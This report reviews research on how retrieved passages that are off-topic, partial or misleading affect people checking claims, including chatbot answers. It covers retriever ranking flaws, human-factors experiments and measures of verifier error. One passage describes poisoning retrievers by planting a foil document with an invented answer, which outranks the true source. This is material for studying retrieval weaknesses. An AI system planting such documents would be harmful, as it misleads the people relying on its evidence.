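# How irrelevant or misleading retrieved evidence affects people who check claims

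## What a verifier sees, and how retrieval can fail

People often check factual claims from politicians, scientific papers or AI chatbots by reading text that software has picked out for them. The software, called a retrieval system, searches a collection such as Wikipedia or the open web and returns a ranked list of passages, each usually a few sentences or a paragraph long. A person, called a verifier in this report, then reads the passages and accepts or rejects the claim. Verifiers include professional fact-checkers, paid crowdworkers and anyone who opens the sources under a chatbot's answer.

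In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave crowdworkers a typical version of the task, judging whether claims were true or false. One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Participants who worked from retrieved text got ten Wikipedia paragraphs per claim, averaging 188 words each, so they could read nearly 1,900 words to judge one claim.

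The verifier sees what the system returned but cannot directly see what it missed. A list of results that lacks the sentence that settles the claim can look much like one that includes it. Researchers therefore study whether people notice that evidence is missing, whether they treat any passage on the right topic as support, and how much accuracy they lose.

*What Else Do I Need to Know?* (Goyal, Briakou and colleagues, 2023), an experiment on judging answers when background is missing, includes an example of this difficulty. A user asks which non-Swedish actress starred in the 2016 film *The Light Between Oceans*. The system answers "Alicia Vikander" and displays a passage about the film. Vikander did star in it, but she is Swedish, and the passage never gives her nationality. (Rachel Weisz, her British co-star, would have been a correct answer.) A verifier who doesn't already know Vikander's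 nationality can't catch the mistake from that passage.

### How a retriever ranks passages

The older way to rank passages is to match words. Its standard form, BM25, adds up a score over the words q of the query:

score = Σ IDF(q) × f(q) × (k + 1) / ( f(q) + k × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg) )

Here f(q) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, IDF(q) is a weight that is higher for words that are rarer in the collection, L is the length of the passage, L_avg is the average passage length, and k and b are constants that engineers set. A short passage that repeats the query's rarer words scores well. Dense retrieval uses a neural network instead of word counts to turn the query and each passage into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Engineers usually train the network to place a question close to passages that answer it, and the system ranks passages by how close they are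 to the query. Dense retrieval can therefore match paraphrases such as "starred in" and "the cast included".

Both scores measure how closely a passage resembles the query. The methods work as well as they do because proof of a claim often resembles the claim, but a passage can also resemble a claim closely without showing whether it is true. The BM25 sum does not depend on word order or on what a sentence asserts.

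Dense retrievers can favor a document that resembles the question over one that answers it, though this is harder to see from their design. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them on 250 factual questions, using a pair of short documents for each. One document contained the sentence with the answer, between two blocks of unrelated text. The other repeated the name of the question's subject but didn't contain the answer. For the question of who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the second document consisted of the title, written twice, and a sentence about the game's mixed reviews. The retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8% of pairs.

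Those figures describe a worst case. The design combines several of the retrievers' weaknesses to favour the foil, since they gave higher scores to short texts, early mentions, repeated names and exact spellings. Few real collections would name the publisher of a video game inside a description of a Nigerian town. When the two documents differed only in whether the answer was there, the best retrievers scored the one with the answer higher on average, but superficial features can outweigh that advantage.

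Retrievers also tend to favour familiar answers. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested eight dense retrievers built on language models. The more strongly the underlying model predicted an answer, the higher the retriever tended to score passages containing it. This tendency was weaker but still present when the passage stated a different relation from the one in the query (correlations of 0.13 to 0.30). The test passages were single sentences made from templates, so the size of the effect in ordinary text is uncertain. If the effect carries over, someone who checks a popular wrong answer may well get a page full of passages that mention it.

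When a query contains "non-Swedish", BM25 raises the score of any passage that contains "Swedish", and "non" does not cancel the increase. Neural retrievers also struggle with negation, enough that researchers have built test sets for it. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) describes NevIR, which has 2,556 pairs of contrasting documents, and ExcluIR, which has 3,452 queries that exclude something. One remedy, in *E-SENS* (2026), is to lower the score of documents that match the excluded part of the query, but this also penalizes valid documents that mention the excluded thing only in passing.

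This remedy could even backfire for a verifier. The passage that refutes "Alicia Vikander" identifies her as Swedish, and the penalty pushes down exactly that kind of text. A search that helps a system find an answer differs from one that helps a person check it. Goyal and colleagues similarly separate the information a model needs to make a correct prediction from the information a user needs to assess it.

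A retriever may find the right passage but rank it too low for a verifier to see. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) presents a tool that checks whether a cited paper supports the sentence citing it. On 65 citations to full papers, a dense retriever put the right passage in its top ten for 75% of citations but in its top three for only 52%. A second model that re-sorted the candidates raised the top-three figure to 69%. For almost a quarter of the citations, a verifier shown only the top three passages, without re-sorting, would have missed evidence that the retriever had ranked between fourth and tenth.

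### Four kinds of evidence

What a verifier can conclude about "Alicia Vikander" depends on which passages arrive.

Evidence is sufficient if a careful reader could use it to decide the claim without outside knowledge. A biography that introduces Vikander as a Swedish actress from Gothenburg is enough to reject her as the answer, because an answer is wrong if it fails even one condition. Confirming an answer takes more evidence. To accept "Rachel Weisz", the verifier needs to learn both that she was in the film and that she isn't Swedish, and those facts may well be in different articles.

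The cast list alone is partial evidence because it shows that Vikander starred in the film but doesn't give her nationality. This is awkward for a reader, since everything in the passage agrees with the answer and the problem is what's missing. The proper verdict is "not enough information", which some verification tasks offer as a third label beside "supported" and "refuted". Si and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues offered only two verdicts and a confidence scale, so participants who noticed the gap still had to choose one of the two.

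An off-topic passage does not help decide the claim, even if it shares the claim's subject or words. For example, a paragraph on the filming of *The Light Between Oceans* in New Zealand and Tasmania could rank high under either retrieval method because it repeats the film's title, but it has no bearing on anyone's nationality.

A misleading passage points the reader towards the wrong verdict. Even a true passage can do this by accident. Vikander acquired British citizenship in 2020, and a hurried verifier who reads this could take it as proof that she is not Swedish, although she holds both citizenships. Someone could also mislead verifiers deliberately by publishing a false biography. Fayyaz and colleagues tried a crude version of this on the retrievers by adding to each foil a sentence with an invented answer. The retrievers ranked the poisoned document above the one with the true answer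 every time.

These labels depend on the claim as well as the passage. The same cast list is sufficient for the claim that Vikander was in the film, partial for the claim that she was its non-Swedish star, and off-topic for a claim about her age. A list of ten passages will often contain several kinds.

Engineers who build question-answering systems sort evidence similarly, but into fewer categories. *Sufficient Context* (2024) uses two, based on whether the documents are enough to infer the answer. *MARA* (2026) has a language model label evidence as sufficient, partially sufficient or insufficient. Neither scheme has a separate label for misleading text. Separating misleading passages from off-topic ones still seems worthwhile for human readers, because a misleading passage gives them a bad reason for a verdict rather than no reason.

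### Full and partial recall

Recall is the usual measure of whether a retriever delivered what the verifier needed. A claim has full recall if the retrieved passages contain everything required to decide it, and partial recall if they contain at least one needed sentence. Si and colleagues used 200 claims that each required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. The ten retrieved passages gave full recall for 81.5% of the claims and partial recall for 93.0%.

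The second figure includes the first. The verifier had all the evidence for 163 claims, some of it for 23 and none for 14. So in this set, which its makers designed to be hard, a good retriever missed evidence for nearly one claim in five, and it more often missed part of the evidence than all of it.

Recall is an imperfect measure of whether the retrieved evidence is sufficient. It counts only the sentences that annotators listed in advance as necessary, so it can understate the quality of the evidence when another sentence gives the same fact. Even with full recall, the results may include misleading passages, and the verifier may stop reading before reaching the sentence that matters.

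### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (false acceptance), as with "Alicia Vikander", or reject a correct one (false rejection). The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers they reject. Discernment combines both errors in one measure, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Someone who accepts everything or flips a coin has a discernment of zero.

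The invented counts below show why the distinction matters. Three verifiers each judge 100 answers, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong.

| Verifier | Correct answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0 points |
| Trusting | 76 | 12 | 84% | 60% | 5% | 35 points |
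| Sceptical | 68 | 4 | 84% | 20% | 15% | 65 points |

The trusting and the sceptical verifier have the same accuracy, but the trusting one accepts three times as many wrong answers. The difference doesn't show in their accuracy because only a fifth of the answers are wrong. If half were wrong and both people kept their habits, the trusting verifier's accuracy would fall to 67.5%, while the sceptical verifier's would barely change, to 82.5%.

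Accuracy figures from different experiments are hard to compare because the share of correct items varies. Goyal and colleagues showed each participant seven correct answers and three wrong ones, so a person who accepted everything would have scored 70%. Si and colleagues used equal numbers of true and false claims, so the same person would have scored 50%.

Verdicts that are right by luck also count towards accuracy. A verifier who accepts "Rachel Weisz" after reading only the cast list is correct, even though the cast list does not support that verdict.

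Studies also report acceptance and stated trust, which readers easily confuse with accuracy. Acceptance is how often people go along with an answer, whether or not it is correct. Stated trust is how much confidence in the system they report on a questionnaire. These three measures do not always change together. When Goyal and colleagues supplied the missing background, participants accepted fewer wrong answers, but the rise in overall accuracy could have been due to chance and ratings of confidence in the model showed no significant change. An experimenter who collected only the ratings would have missed the drop in wrong answers accepted. The study also recorded participants' confidence in their own verdicts, which is a separate measure.

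Verifiers' mistakes matter for AI because developers use human verdicts on factual answers to train and grade models. When a verifier accepts a wrong answer on thin evidence, the mistake can become a wrong label. Developers also use human verdicts to justify automatic graders. *Sufficient Context*, for example, had a language model mark free-form answers and cited that model's record of agreement with human judgments. Mocan and colleagues scored their citation checker against human verdicts, with evidence passages that came partly from the checker's own proposals.

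## What an uninformative passage should do to a judgment, and what psychology finds it does

The paragraph about filming in New Zealand and Tasmania should have no effect on whether a verifier accepts "Alicia Vikander", while the cast list should have some. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when evidence arrives, puts a number on each effect and so gives a standard for judging what people actually do. In its odds form the rule is one multiplication:

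odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 50% means odds of 1, and a belief of 75% means odds of 3. The likelihood ratio is a property of the passage:

likelihood ratio = P(verifier sees this passage, if the claim is true) / P(verifier sees this passage, if the claim is false)

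The retriever returns the filming paragraph because it repeats the film's title, and would return it whatever Vikander's nationality was. The two probabilities are therefore equal, so their ratio is 1 and the verifier's belief should not change. The ratios for ten such passages also multiply to 1, however long or reliable the passages are.

Weak evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. In New Hampshire Public Radio's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo gives an example with two bags of sweets. One holds 45 caramels and 55 red candies, and the other holds 55 caramels and 45 green candies. Someone who draws a caramel from an unknown bag should slightly favour the second bag. The ratio is 55/45, or about 1.22, which raises the probability that it is the second bag from 50% to 55%.

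A passage found by searching for the claim's own words is often weaker evidence than the caramel. Rumours, denials and loosely related articles all repeat those words, so a search tends to find something whether or not the claim is true. Suppose it returns a matching passage for 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so a verifier who starts at 50% belief should move to about 53%. Ten independent passages of that strength would raise belief to about 76%. But passages from a single search are seldom independent, and ten copies of the same press release should leave the verifier at 53%.

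These figures reflect only that a matching passage appeared, but what the passage states can matter far more. Suppose a biography would call Vikander Swedish 95% of the time if she is Swedish and 1% of the time if she isn't. Reading there that she is Swedish should cut belief in "non-Swedish" from 50% to about 1%.

Evidence for one part of a claim should raise belief in the whole claim, but only up to a limit. If a verifier gives a 70% chance to each of two independent conditions, that the actress was in the film and that she isn't Swedish, the chance that both hold is 49%. A cast list that confirms she was in the film should raise this to 70%, and more cast lists shouldn't change it.

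### When the search finds nothing

People who check claims also have to decide what a lack of evidence means. Logic textbooks traditionally treat "nobody has shown it, so it is false" as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that some versions are legitimate probabilistic reasoning, and that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones. The strength of such an argument depends on how likely the evidence was to turn up if the claim were true.

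Suppose a verifier thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and the retrieved passages would document it 70% of the time if it were true and never if it were false. The probability of finding nothing is then 30% if the claim is true and 100% if it is false. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.3, which should lower the verifier's belief from 50% to about 23%. If the passages would document a true claim only 20% of the time, the verifier sees the same empty result, but the ratio is 0.8 and belief should fall only to about 44%.

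The 70% combines the chance that the collection contains the proof with the chance that the retriever finds it. A verifier therefore needs to know both the retriever's recall and how well the collection covers the subject before concluding anything from a lack of proof in the results, but a page of results normally includes neither number.

The calculation also assumed that nobody had published a refutation of a false claim. Often someone has, and if the search would have found it, finding nothing is weaker evidence against the claim. If the retriever finds refutations for 60% of false claims and confirmations for 70% of true ones, the likelihood ratio for finding neither is 0.3/0.4, and belief falls only from 50% to about 43%. If refutations would turn up 90% of the time, as they might for a famous hoax, finding neither should raise belief to 75%.

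In the test set Si and colleagues used, Wikipedia contained the evidence needed to decide each claim, but the retriever sometimes returned none of it. If the retriever failed equally often on true and false claims, participants had no reason to treat missing evidence as a sign that a claim was false.

### Irrelevant details and diluted predictions

Psychologists have long tested whether people ignore evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1. In the best-known work, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) asked people to predict a student's grade average. When people were told only that the student studied 3 hours a week, or 31, they made predictions far from the average. When they also read irrelevant facts, such as how many plants the student kept, their predictions were closer to the average, sometimes much closer. Psychologists call this the dilution effect.

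Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the test with 160 undergraduates. They added details about a student called Robert: he was cheerful, he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, and he had never dated one person for longer than two months. At least 80% of a separate group had rated each detail as useless for predicting grades. Most raters also denied that such details suggested an average student, which rules out that inference as an explanation for predictions near the average.

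Students who knew only Robert's study hours predicted a grade 0.575 points away from the university average of 3.0. Adding the irrelevant details reduced that distance to 0.315. Evidence that contradicted the study hours, such as that a hard-working Robert found his courses boring, reduced it to 0.175. The irrelevant details therefore reduced the distance about two thirds as much as the relevant counter-evidence did.

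Some of the students expected to explain their impressions in a taped interview afterwards, and their predictions shrank from 0.62 points to 0.11. Their written thoughts suggest why: one student took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, and another took his cheerfulness for superficiality. The students who expected an interview also made more use of extra evidence that was relevant. They tried harder to use everything but were no better at telling which facts were useful. Professional fact-checkers may have the same problem, since they have to defend their verdicts in public.

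The evidence for the basic effect is weaker than its long history suggests. *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction* (Highhouse, Freier and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered version of the grade task, with the plan fixed in advance. Its 796 participants showed no dilution. Tetlock and Boettger's comparison among students who expected no interview had 40 participants, so the newer result deserves more weight for grade predictions. It doesn't show what happens when people expect to justify their judgments, or in other tasks. Tetlock and Boettger also found dilution when the same students judged how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser.

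The type of irrelevant detail may explain some of the disagreement. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, concluded from two experiments that details dilute a prediction when they make the person seem a poorer fit for the category. For example, a tennis player seems less like a typical idler, regardless of how tennis affects grades. Details typical of an idler could strengthen the prediction.

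Another explanation applies more directly to retrieved text. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, which tested judgments of a product, attributes part of the effect to people assuming, as they do in ordinary conversation, that whatever they are told is relevant. A verifier may well assume the same about a paragraph from a search tool, even though the tool may have displayed it only because it shares words with the query.

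### Weak support that lowers belief

Dilution pulls a judgment towards the middle. In 2011 Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman reported that people can even believe a prediction less after reading weak evidence in its favour. They called this the weak evidence effect (Brown University, 2011).

For one question, participants estimated how likely it was that hybrid and electric cars would make up a fifth of American cars by 2025. Some first read that the Senate had passed a bill with a $250 tax credit for buyers. They gave lower estimates than participants who hadn't read this, although other people rated the tax credit as evidence in favour.

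New Hampshire Public Radio describes another experiment, on the 2010 American elections. Participants who learned that a Denver newspaper had endorsed a Republican candidate in one close race put the party's chance of winning the House of Representatives at 56.3 out of 100. Those who learned nothing put it at 64.8. The Republicans won, so a true and mildly supportive fact had moved people's estimates away from the right answer.

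Fernbach and colleagues attribute this to people concentrating on the one cause in front of them and forgetting the others. A participant given no evidence might think of fuel prices or better batteries, but one who reads about a $250 credit thinks about whether $250 is enough.

Readers in an online discussion, *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, raised a more charitable reading, that someone who offers only a feeble reason for a claim probably lacks a better one. One added that a small tax credit also suggests that Congress has little enthusiasm for electric cars. The paper's abstract, reprinted there, reports that the second of five experiments ruled out the inference that stronger evidence was missing.

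Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) found in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* that this inference can nevertheless produce the effect. In their preregistered experiment, 723 participants played a game about five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A contestant who could see all five could show one to a judge. Some participants saw a contestant who wanted the judge to decide that the sticks averaged more than five inches, and others saw one who wanted the opposite verdict. Before acting as judge, each participant said which stick they would expect a contestant to show.

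About two thirds of people expected a contestant to present the strongest evidence first, such as the longest stick when arguing for "longer". When these people saw weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick, their belief in the contestant's case averaged 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. Their response was sensible, because if six inches is the longest of the five sticks and the rest vary evenly below it, the average is only about four inches. The remaining third, who had not expected the strongest stick first, averaged 50.1.

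The researchers did not assign these expectations at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Their model comparison is also less decisive than the averages. The model that used each person's expectation scored about 3 points better than one in which people mark down any evidence below a minimum strength, but each score had a standard error of about 9.

A verifier who thinks a retrieval system ranks the best available evidence first will reasonably count a weak top result against the claim. But the dense retriever that Mocan and colleagues tested often ranked the right passage below the top three. With a retriever like that, weak top results are poor evidence that nothing stronger exists, and verifiers who rejected claims because of them would reject some true ones.

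### Photographs and words that prove nothing

Other experiments found that uninformative material made people more likely to accept a claim. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) tested material that relates to a claim but gives no evidence for or against it. "Truthiness" is the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for a feeling of truth that doesn't come from facts.

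In the first experiment, 92 students in New Zealand saw the names of celebrities, half of them with a photograph of the person at work. Some students judged the claim "This famous person is alive" and others "This famous person is dead", with three seconds for each answer. The photographs made students more inclined to answer "true" to both claims, although a photograph of a politician at a podium, for example, doesn't show whether he has died since. A repeat with 48 students in Canada gave the same result. In both experiments, the effect was reliable for unfamiliar names but not for familiar ones.

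The next experiment, with 54 students, is the most relevant to retrieved passages. The researchers replaced some photographs with short verbal descriptions of the person's sex, ethnicity, hair and occupation, plus an object such as a podium. The descriptions increased "true" answers about as much as the photographs did, so the effect doesn't depend on people's trust in pictures.

A final experiment with 70 students used trivia, such as the claim that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches, shown with a picture of macadamias. The pictures mainly affected hard items, which people got right 40% to 60% of the time. People usually look up evidence for hard claims like these, since they have less need to look up what they already know.

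Newman and colleagues suggest that related material helps people imagine the claim, and that people mistake what they imagine for evidence. In the best-supported explanation, described by Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), a photograph of a thermometer makes it easier to process the claim that the liquid metal inside one is magnesium (it is mercury), and people take that ease as a sign of truth. On this account, a passage that makes a claim harder to follow should make it seem less true.

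Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015) replicated the effect several times in *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts*, and found that whether it appears depends on the setting in which people judge the claims. *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) reports that it lasts beyond the few seconds of the original judgment. The 2015 replications share authors with the first study, so a large preregistered test by an independent group, like the one Highhouse and colleagues ran for the dilution effect, would be more informative.

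### Three predictions for fact-checking

These findings suggest different ways an uninformative passage could affect verifiers. If related text makes claims feel true, verifiers will accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. If weak support disappoints them, they will reject more. If useless details dilute the useful ones, they will get worse at telling correct answers from incorrect answers. The invented counts below show what an experimenter would see in each case.

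| Outcome | Related finding | Correct answers accepted (of 100) | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uninformative passages | None | 77 | 23 | 54 points |
| Default to acceptance | Photographs and descriptions | 89 | 40 | 49 points |
| Default to rejection | Weak evidence effect | 60 | 11 | 49 points |
| Lost discernment | Dilution effect | 60 | 40 | 20 points |

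False acceptance rises from 23% to 40% whether verifiers start accepting answers by default or become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. An experimenter who counted only the wrong answers accepted couldn't tell which had happened, although verifiers in the first case need more scepticism and those in the second need better evidence. Experiments that place off-topic passages beside answers therefore have to report both how often people accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones.

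Dilution may also leave verdicts unchanged. A verifier whose belief in a correct answer drops from 90% to 60% will still accept it if the only choices are true and false. The drop would appear in their stated confidence, or in more frequent use of a "not enough information" label if one were offered.

It is hard to tell from the laboratory work which outcome is most likely. The photograph experiments come closest to a quick glance at the sources under a chatbot's answer, but three seconds is too short to read a paragraph and notice what it leaves out. More time may not be enough, since Tetlock and Boettger gave their students five minutes to think about a few sentences and still found dilution. Their task also had no correct answer, because Robert was invented, so it measured how far predictions moved but not whether they were wrong.

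Irrelevance was also unusually easy to see in that experiment, because nearly everyone agrees that a student's cheerfulness is a poor guide to his grades. But a retriever selects passages because they resemble the claim, so a verifier may have to read closely to discover that one is off-topic. An off-topic paragraph in a long list of results also takes up time and attention even if the verifier gives it no weight, and none of these laboratory tasks measured that time or attention.

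## Experiments in which researchers chose the passages

To test whether people notice useless passages, Goyal and colleagues controlled every paragraph their participants read, so they knew which ones were useless. They took questions from HotpotQA, a collection whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, and kept those that needed exactly two. Everyone saw the first paragraph, which contained the correct answer. The researchers then withheld the second paragraph, supplied it, or replaced it with an off-topic one.

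One question was which of the outlets journalist Prakhar Gupta wrote for had closed after the death of Rajaji, an Indian statesman. The first paragraph lists five outlets, including the magazine *Swarajya* and the website South Asian Voices. The AI's answer, "South Asian Voices", was wrong. The second paragraph gives the history of *Swarajya*, which declined after Rajaji died in 1972 and closed in 1980. The off-topic replacement was a short biography of Rajaji that gives the date of his death but mentions none of the outlets.

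Each off-topic paragraph came from a search on the question itself, so it resembled the mistakes that retrievers make.

The answers came from BERT, an early language model with 336 million parameters, very small by current standards. The model's age matters less than the kind of mistake it made, because the experiment measured people's reactions. BERT copied its answers from the first paragraph, so every wrong answer appeared in the text on the screen and looked at least partly supported, as "Alicia Vikander" did beside the cast list.

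The researchers analysed data from 95 American crowdworkers. Each judged ten answers, seven correct and three wrong, and rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 5. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 70%. There were four groups, of about 24 people each if the split was even. One group never saw the second paragraph, another always saw it, and a third always saw it with the key sentences highlighted in both paragraphs. The fourth, the mixed group, saw the useful paragraph for about half the questions and an off-topic one for the rest.

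### Judging without the needed paragraph

Without the second paragraph, participants accepted 89% of correct answers and 61% of wrong ones. When they were also given that paragraph, they had all the information they needed, but they still accepted 47% of wrong answers. Their acceptance of correct answers barely changed.

| Second paragraph | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | Accuracy |
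|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 89% | 61% | 28 points | 73% |
| Always useful | 88% | 47% | 41 points | 77% |
| Mixed group, useful | 93% | 53% | 40 points | 78% |
| Mixed group, off-topic | 74% | 60% | 14 points | 65% |

Goyal and colleagues describe the 61% as over-reliance on the AI, which seems too harsh for at least some of it. Someone who knows that the AI is right 70% of the time, and who finds nothing for or against an answer, will score best by accepting it. One participant described doing roughly this when the article covered only one of the two games in the question, accepting the answer because the AI seemed to be right most of the time. The participant also reported feeling "certain", which is harder to defend because the AI's record justifies only about 70% confidence.

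With the useful paragraph, people were also more confident in their judgments, including the wrong ones. Average confidence rose from 3.55 to 3.89 for wrong judgments and from 4.05 to 4.49 for correct ones. Because they ran many tests, the researchers counted a difference as significant only if its p-value, the probability of seeing such a difference by chance, was below 0.01. Neither increase met this threshold (p = 0.03 and p = 0.08), although they call the effect significant in their list of findings. The p-value of 0.08 may be a misprint, because the reported standard errors imply that the increase for correct judgments is about six times its standard error.

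The fall in wrong answers accepted is only borderline significant, at p = 0.01. The paper gives the standard error of the 61% figure as 6 points in one place and 4 in another. The fall is about 1.9 standard errors with the first value and about 2.5 with the second. A benefit is plausible, since the second paragraph contained what people needed to catch the mistake, but its size is uncertain.

### Did people notice the off-topic paragraph?

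The mixed group provides the fairest comparison because the same people saw both kinds of paragraph. They accepted 74% of correct answers when the paragraph was off-topic and 93% when it was useful, a statistically significant difference. Their average confidence was also lower with off-topic paragraphs, falling from 4.12 to 3.67 in correct judgments and from 3.70 to 3.16 in mistaken ones. If people took any related paragraph as support, neither acceptance nor confidence should have dropped much, so they probably noticed something was wrong.

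Noticing this did not help them catch errors. They accepted 60% of wrong answers shown with an off-topic paragraph, about the same as the 61% accepted by the group that had no second paragraph. They accepted 53% of wrong answers shown with a useful paragraph, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Their doubts led them to reject correct answers but few additional wrong ones. Their overall accuracy with off-topic paragraphs was 65%, compared with the 70% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

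Verifiers who recognise that a paragraph is useless can, at best, do as well as they would have without it. Acceptance of correct answers should then have stayed near 89%, so the fall to 74% needs an explanation.

Verifiers were possibly disappointed by weak evidence, as in the weak evidence effect, but some of the "useless" paragraphs may also have been misleading. Goyal and colleagues print five examples, and in two of them the off-topic paragraph suggests an alternative to a correct answer. One question asked which Taiwanese actress and model stars in the film *Love*. The AI correctly answered "Shu Qi", but the off-topic paragraph introduced Lorene Ren, who is also a Taiwanese actress and model. Another question asked which act a court had found constitutional, and the off-topic paragraph described a different act that the Supreme Court had upheld. Either paragraph may have misled verifiers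 into rejecting the AI's answer. Five examples can't show how common such paragraphs were, but a search using the question's own words will tend to find them.

The useful paragraphs also had flaws. One question was about a 1965 film starring Jon Voight, but according to the useful paragraph, *Midnight Cowboy* came out in 1969 and was based on a 1965 novel. A careful reader could reject the AI's correct answer because of that mismatch. The researchers acknowledge that the dataset probably contains such human errors.

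The comparison is based on few judgments. If the mixed group had 24 people, the 60% comes from about 36 judgments and has a standard error of 8 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-40s to the mid-70s. The experiment therefore can't rule out that off-topic paragraphs made people more sceptical of all answers, rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

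The gap in discernment between useful and off-topic paragraphs (40 points against 14) is about two standard errors, if the judgments are treated as independent. The gap between an off-topic paragraph and none (14 against 28) is only a little over one standard error, and it compares different people. An appendix reports that people were significantly less accurate with an off-topic paragraph than with none (65% against 78%). But the main text puts accuracy without a second paragraph at 73%, and the appendix's confidence ratings match those of the group that always saw the useful paragraph, so the researchers may have compared the wrong groups. The main text's figures suggest that an off-topic paragraph is probably somewhat worse than none, but the evidence isn't strong.

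Seeing useless paragraphs on some questions may also have affected people's judgments on others. When people in the mixed group got the useful paragraph, they were about as accurate as the group that always got it, but less confident in their correct judgments (4.12 versus 4.44).

### Rejecting when the passages fall short

More recent experiments have given people passages for checking AI answers but have not varied how relevant the passages were. One of them suggests that people reject answers by default. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 crowdworkers to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about conservation research. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer according to BM25, and a third read a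 language model's explanation of the answer.

People with the three paragraphs accepted 64.7% of answers, significantly fewer than the 70% that were correct. People with the full article accepted 71.5%. Overall accuracy was similar, at 83.1% with the three paragraphs and 85.7% with the full article. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, these figures imply the following rates.

| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
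|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | about 91% | about 26% | about 65 points |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | about 84% | about 19% | about 65 points |
| Model's explanation | about 98% | about 60% | about 39 points |

The paragraphs made people more sceptical but no worse at telling correct from incorrect. People took an average of 33 seconds per correct judgment with the paragraphs, compared with 46 seconds with the full article.

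The extra rejections came mainly on complex answers, such as lists of threats to an animal or summaries of a study's findings, which three paragraphs could easily fail to cover in full. Irons and colleagues speculate that people preferred to reject an answer when the passages were not enough to confirm it. That would explain the pattern, but they couldn't test it because they did not vary whether the passages were sufficient.

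These people leaned towards rejection, whereas Goyal's participants, given only one of two needed paragraphs, accepted most wrong answers. Differences in the wrong answers probably explain much of this. Here, a language model had invented them on request, giving Alberta, Canada, for example, as the location of a study in Scotland. If an answer came from an article, the paragraphs that match it best should contain some trace of it, so finding none is evidence against it. Goyal's wrong answers came from BERT and were always in the displayed paragraph, so a reader who looked for the name would find it.

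### Highlighting the useful sentences

Goyal's participants may have missed mistakes because they didn't read closely enough to find the sentence that mattered. The experiment tested this by highlighting, for one group, the sentences that HotpotQA's annotators had marked as the ones each question depends on. That group accepted 46% of wrong answers, compared with 47% without highlights, and was just as confident in its mistakes. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but pointing people to the right sentence clearly didn't solve the problem.

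An older and much larger experiment found that useful highlights often saved time but did not significantly improve accuracy over plain text. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, collected 14,085 judgments from 1,337 crowdworkers. The workers classified documents rather than checking claims. They decided, for instance, whether a paper's abstract described technology for online social interaction, or whether an Amazon review was about a book. The researchers varied the share of documents with useful highlights from none to all. The time saved reached 44% on longer pages of abstracts.

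Ramírez and colleagues found that bad highlights could lower accuracy. Unlike most studies of retrieved evidence, theirs separated highlights that gave no help from those that could lead a worker to the wrong decision. For the abstracts about technology, they report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of relevant papers that workers found with the share of their selections that were right. Workers scored 0.717 with plain text, between 0.681 and 0.700 with unhelpful highlights, and between 0.178 and 0.551 with misleading ones. The documents behind these scores differed, and those that attracted misleading highlights may have been harder to begin with, so the highlights may not explain the whole drop. Still, the contrast suggests that an experiment that groups useless and misleading passages together, as Goyal's seems partly to have done, could get most of its effect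 from the misleading ones.

Workers were sometimes less accurate with a mixture of good and bad highlights than with bad ones alone. On the Amazon reviews, they were least accurate when a third of the documents had useful highlights, and significantly less accurate than when none did. Workers who saw only bad highlights were also surprisingly fast, and the researchers think these workers learned to ignore the highlights. If verifiers learn to ignore bad passages in the same way, a retriever that fails some of the time, as it did for Goyal's mixed group, could be harder to cope with than one that always fails.

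Highlights can also make a wrong answer more convincing, depending on who chooses them. In *HoT* (2025), Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues had language models answer arithmetic and reading-comprehension problems, marking facts in each question and the matching phrases in their answers. The researchers then gave 63 students up to two minutes to judge each answer, either with the highlights or with them removed.

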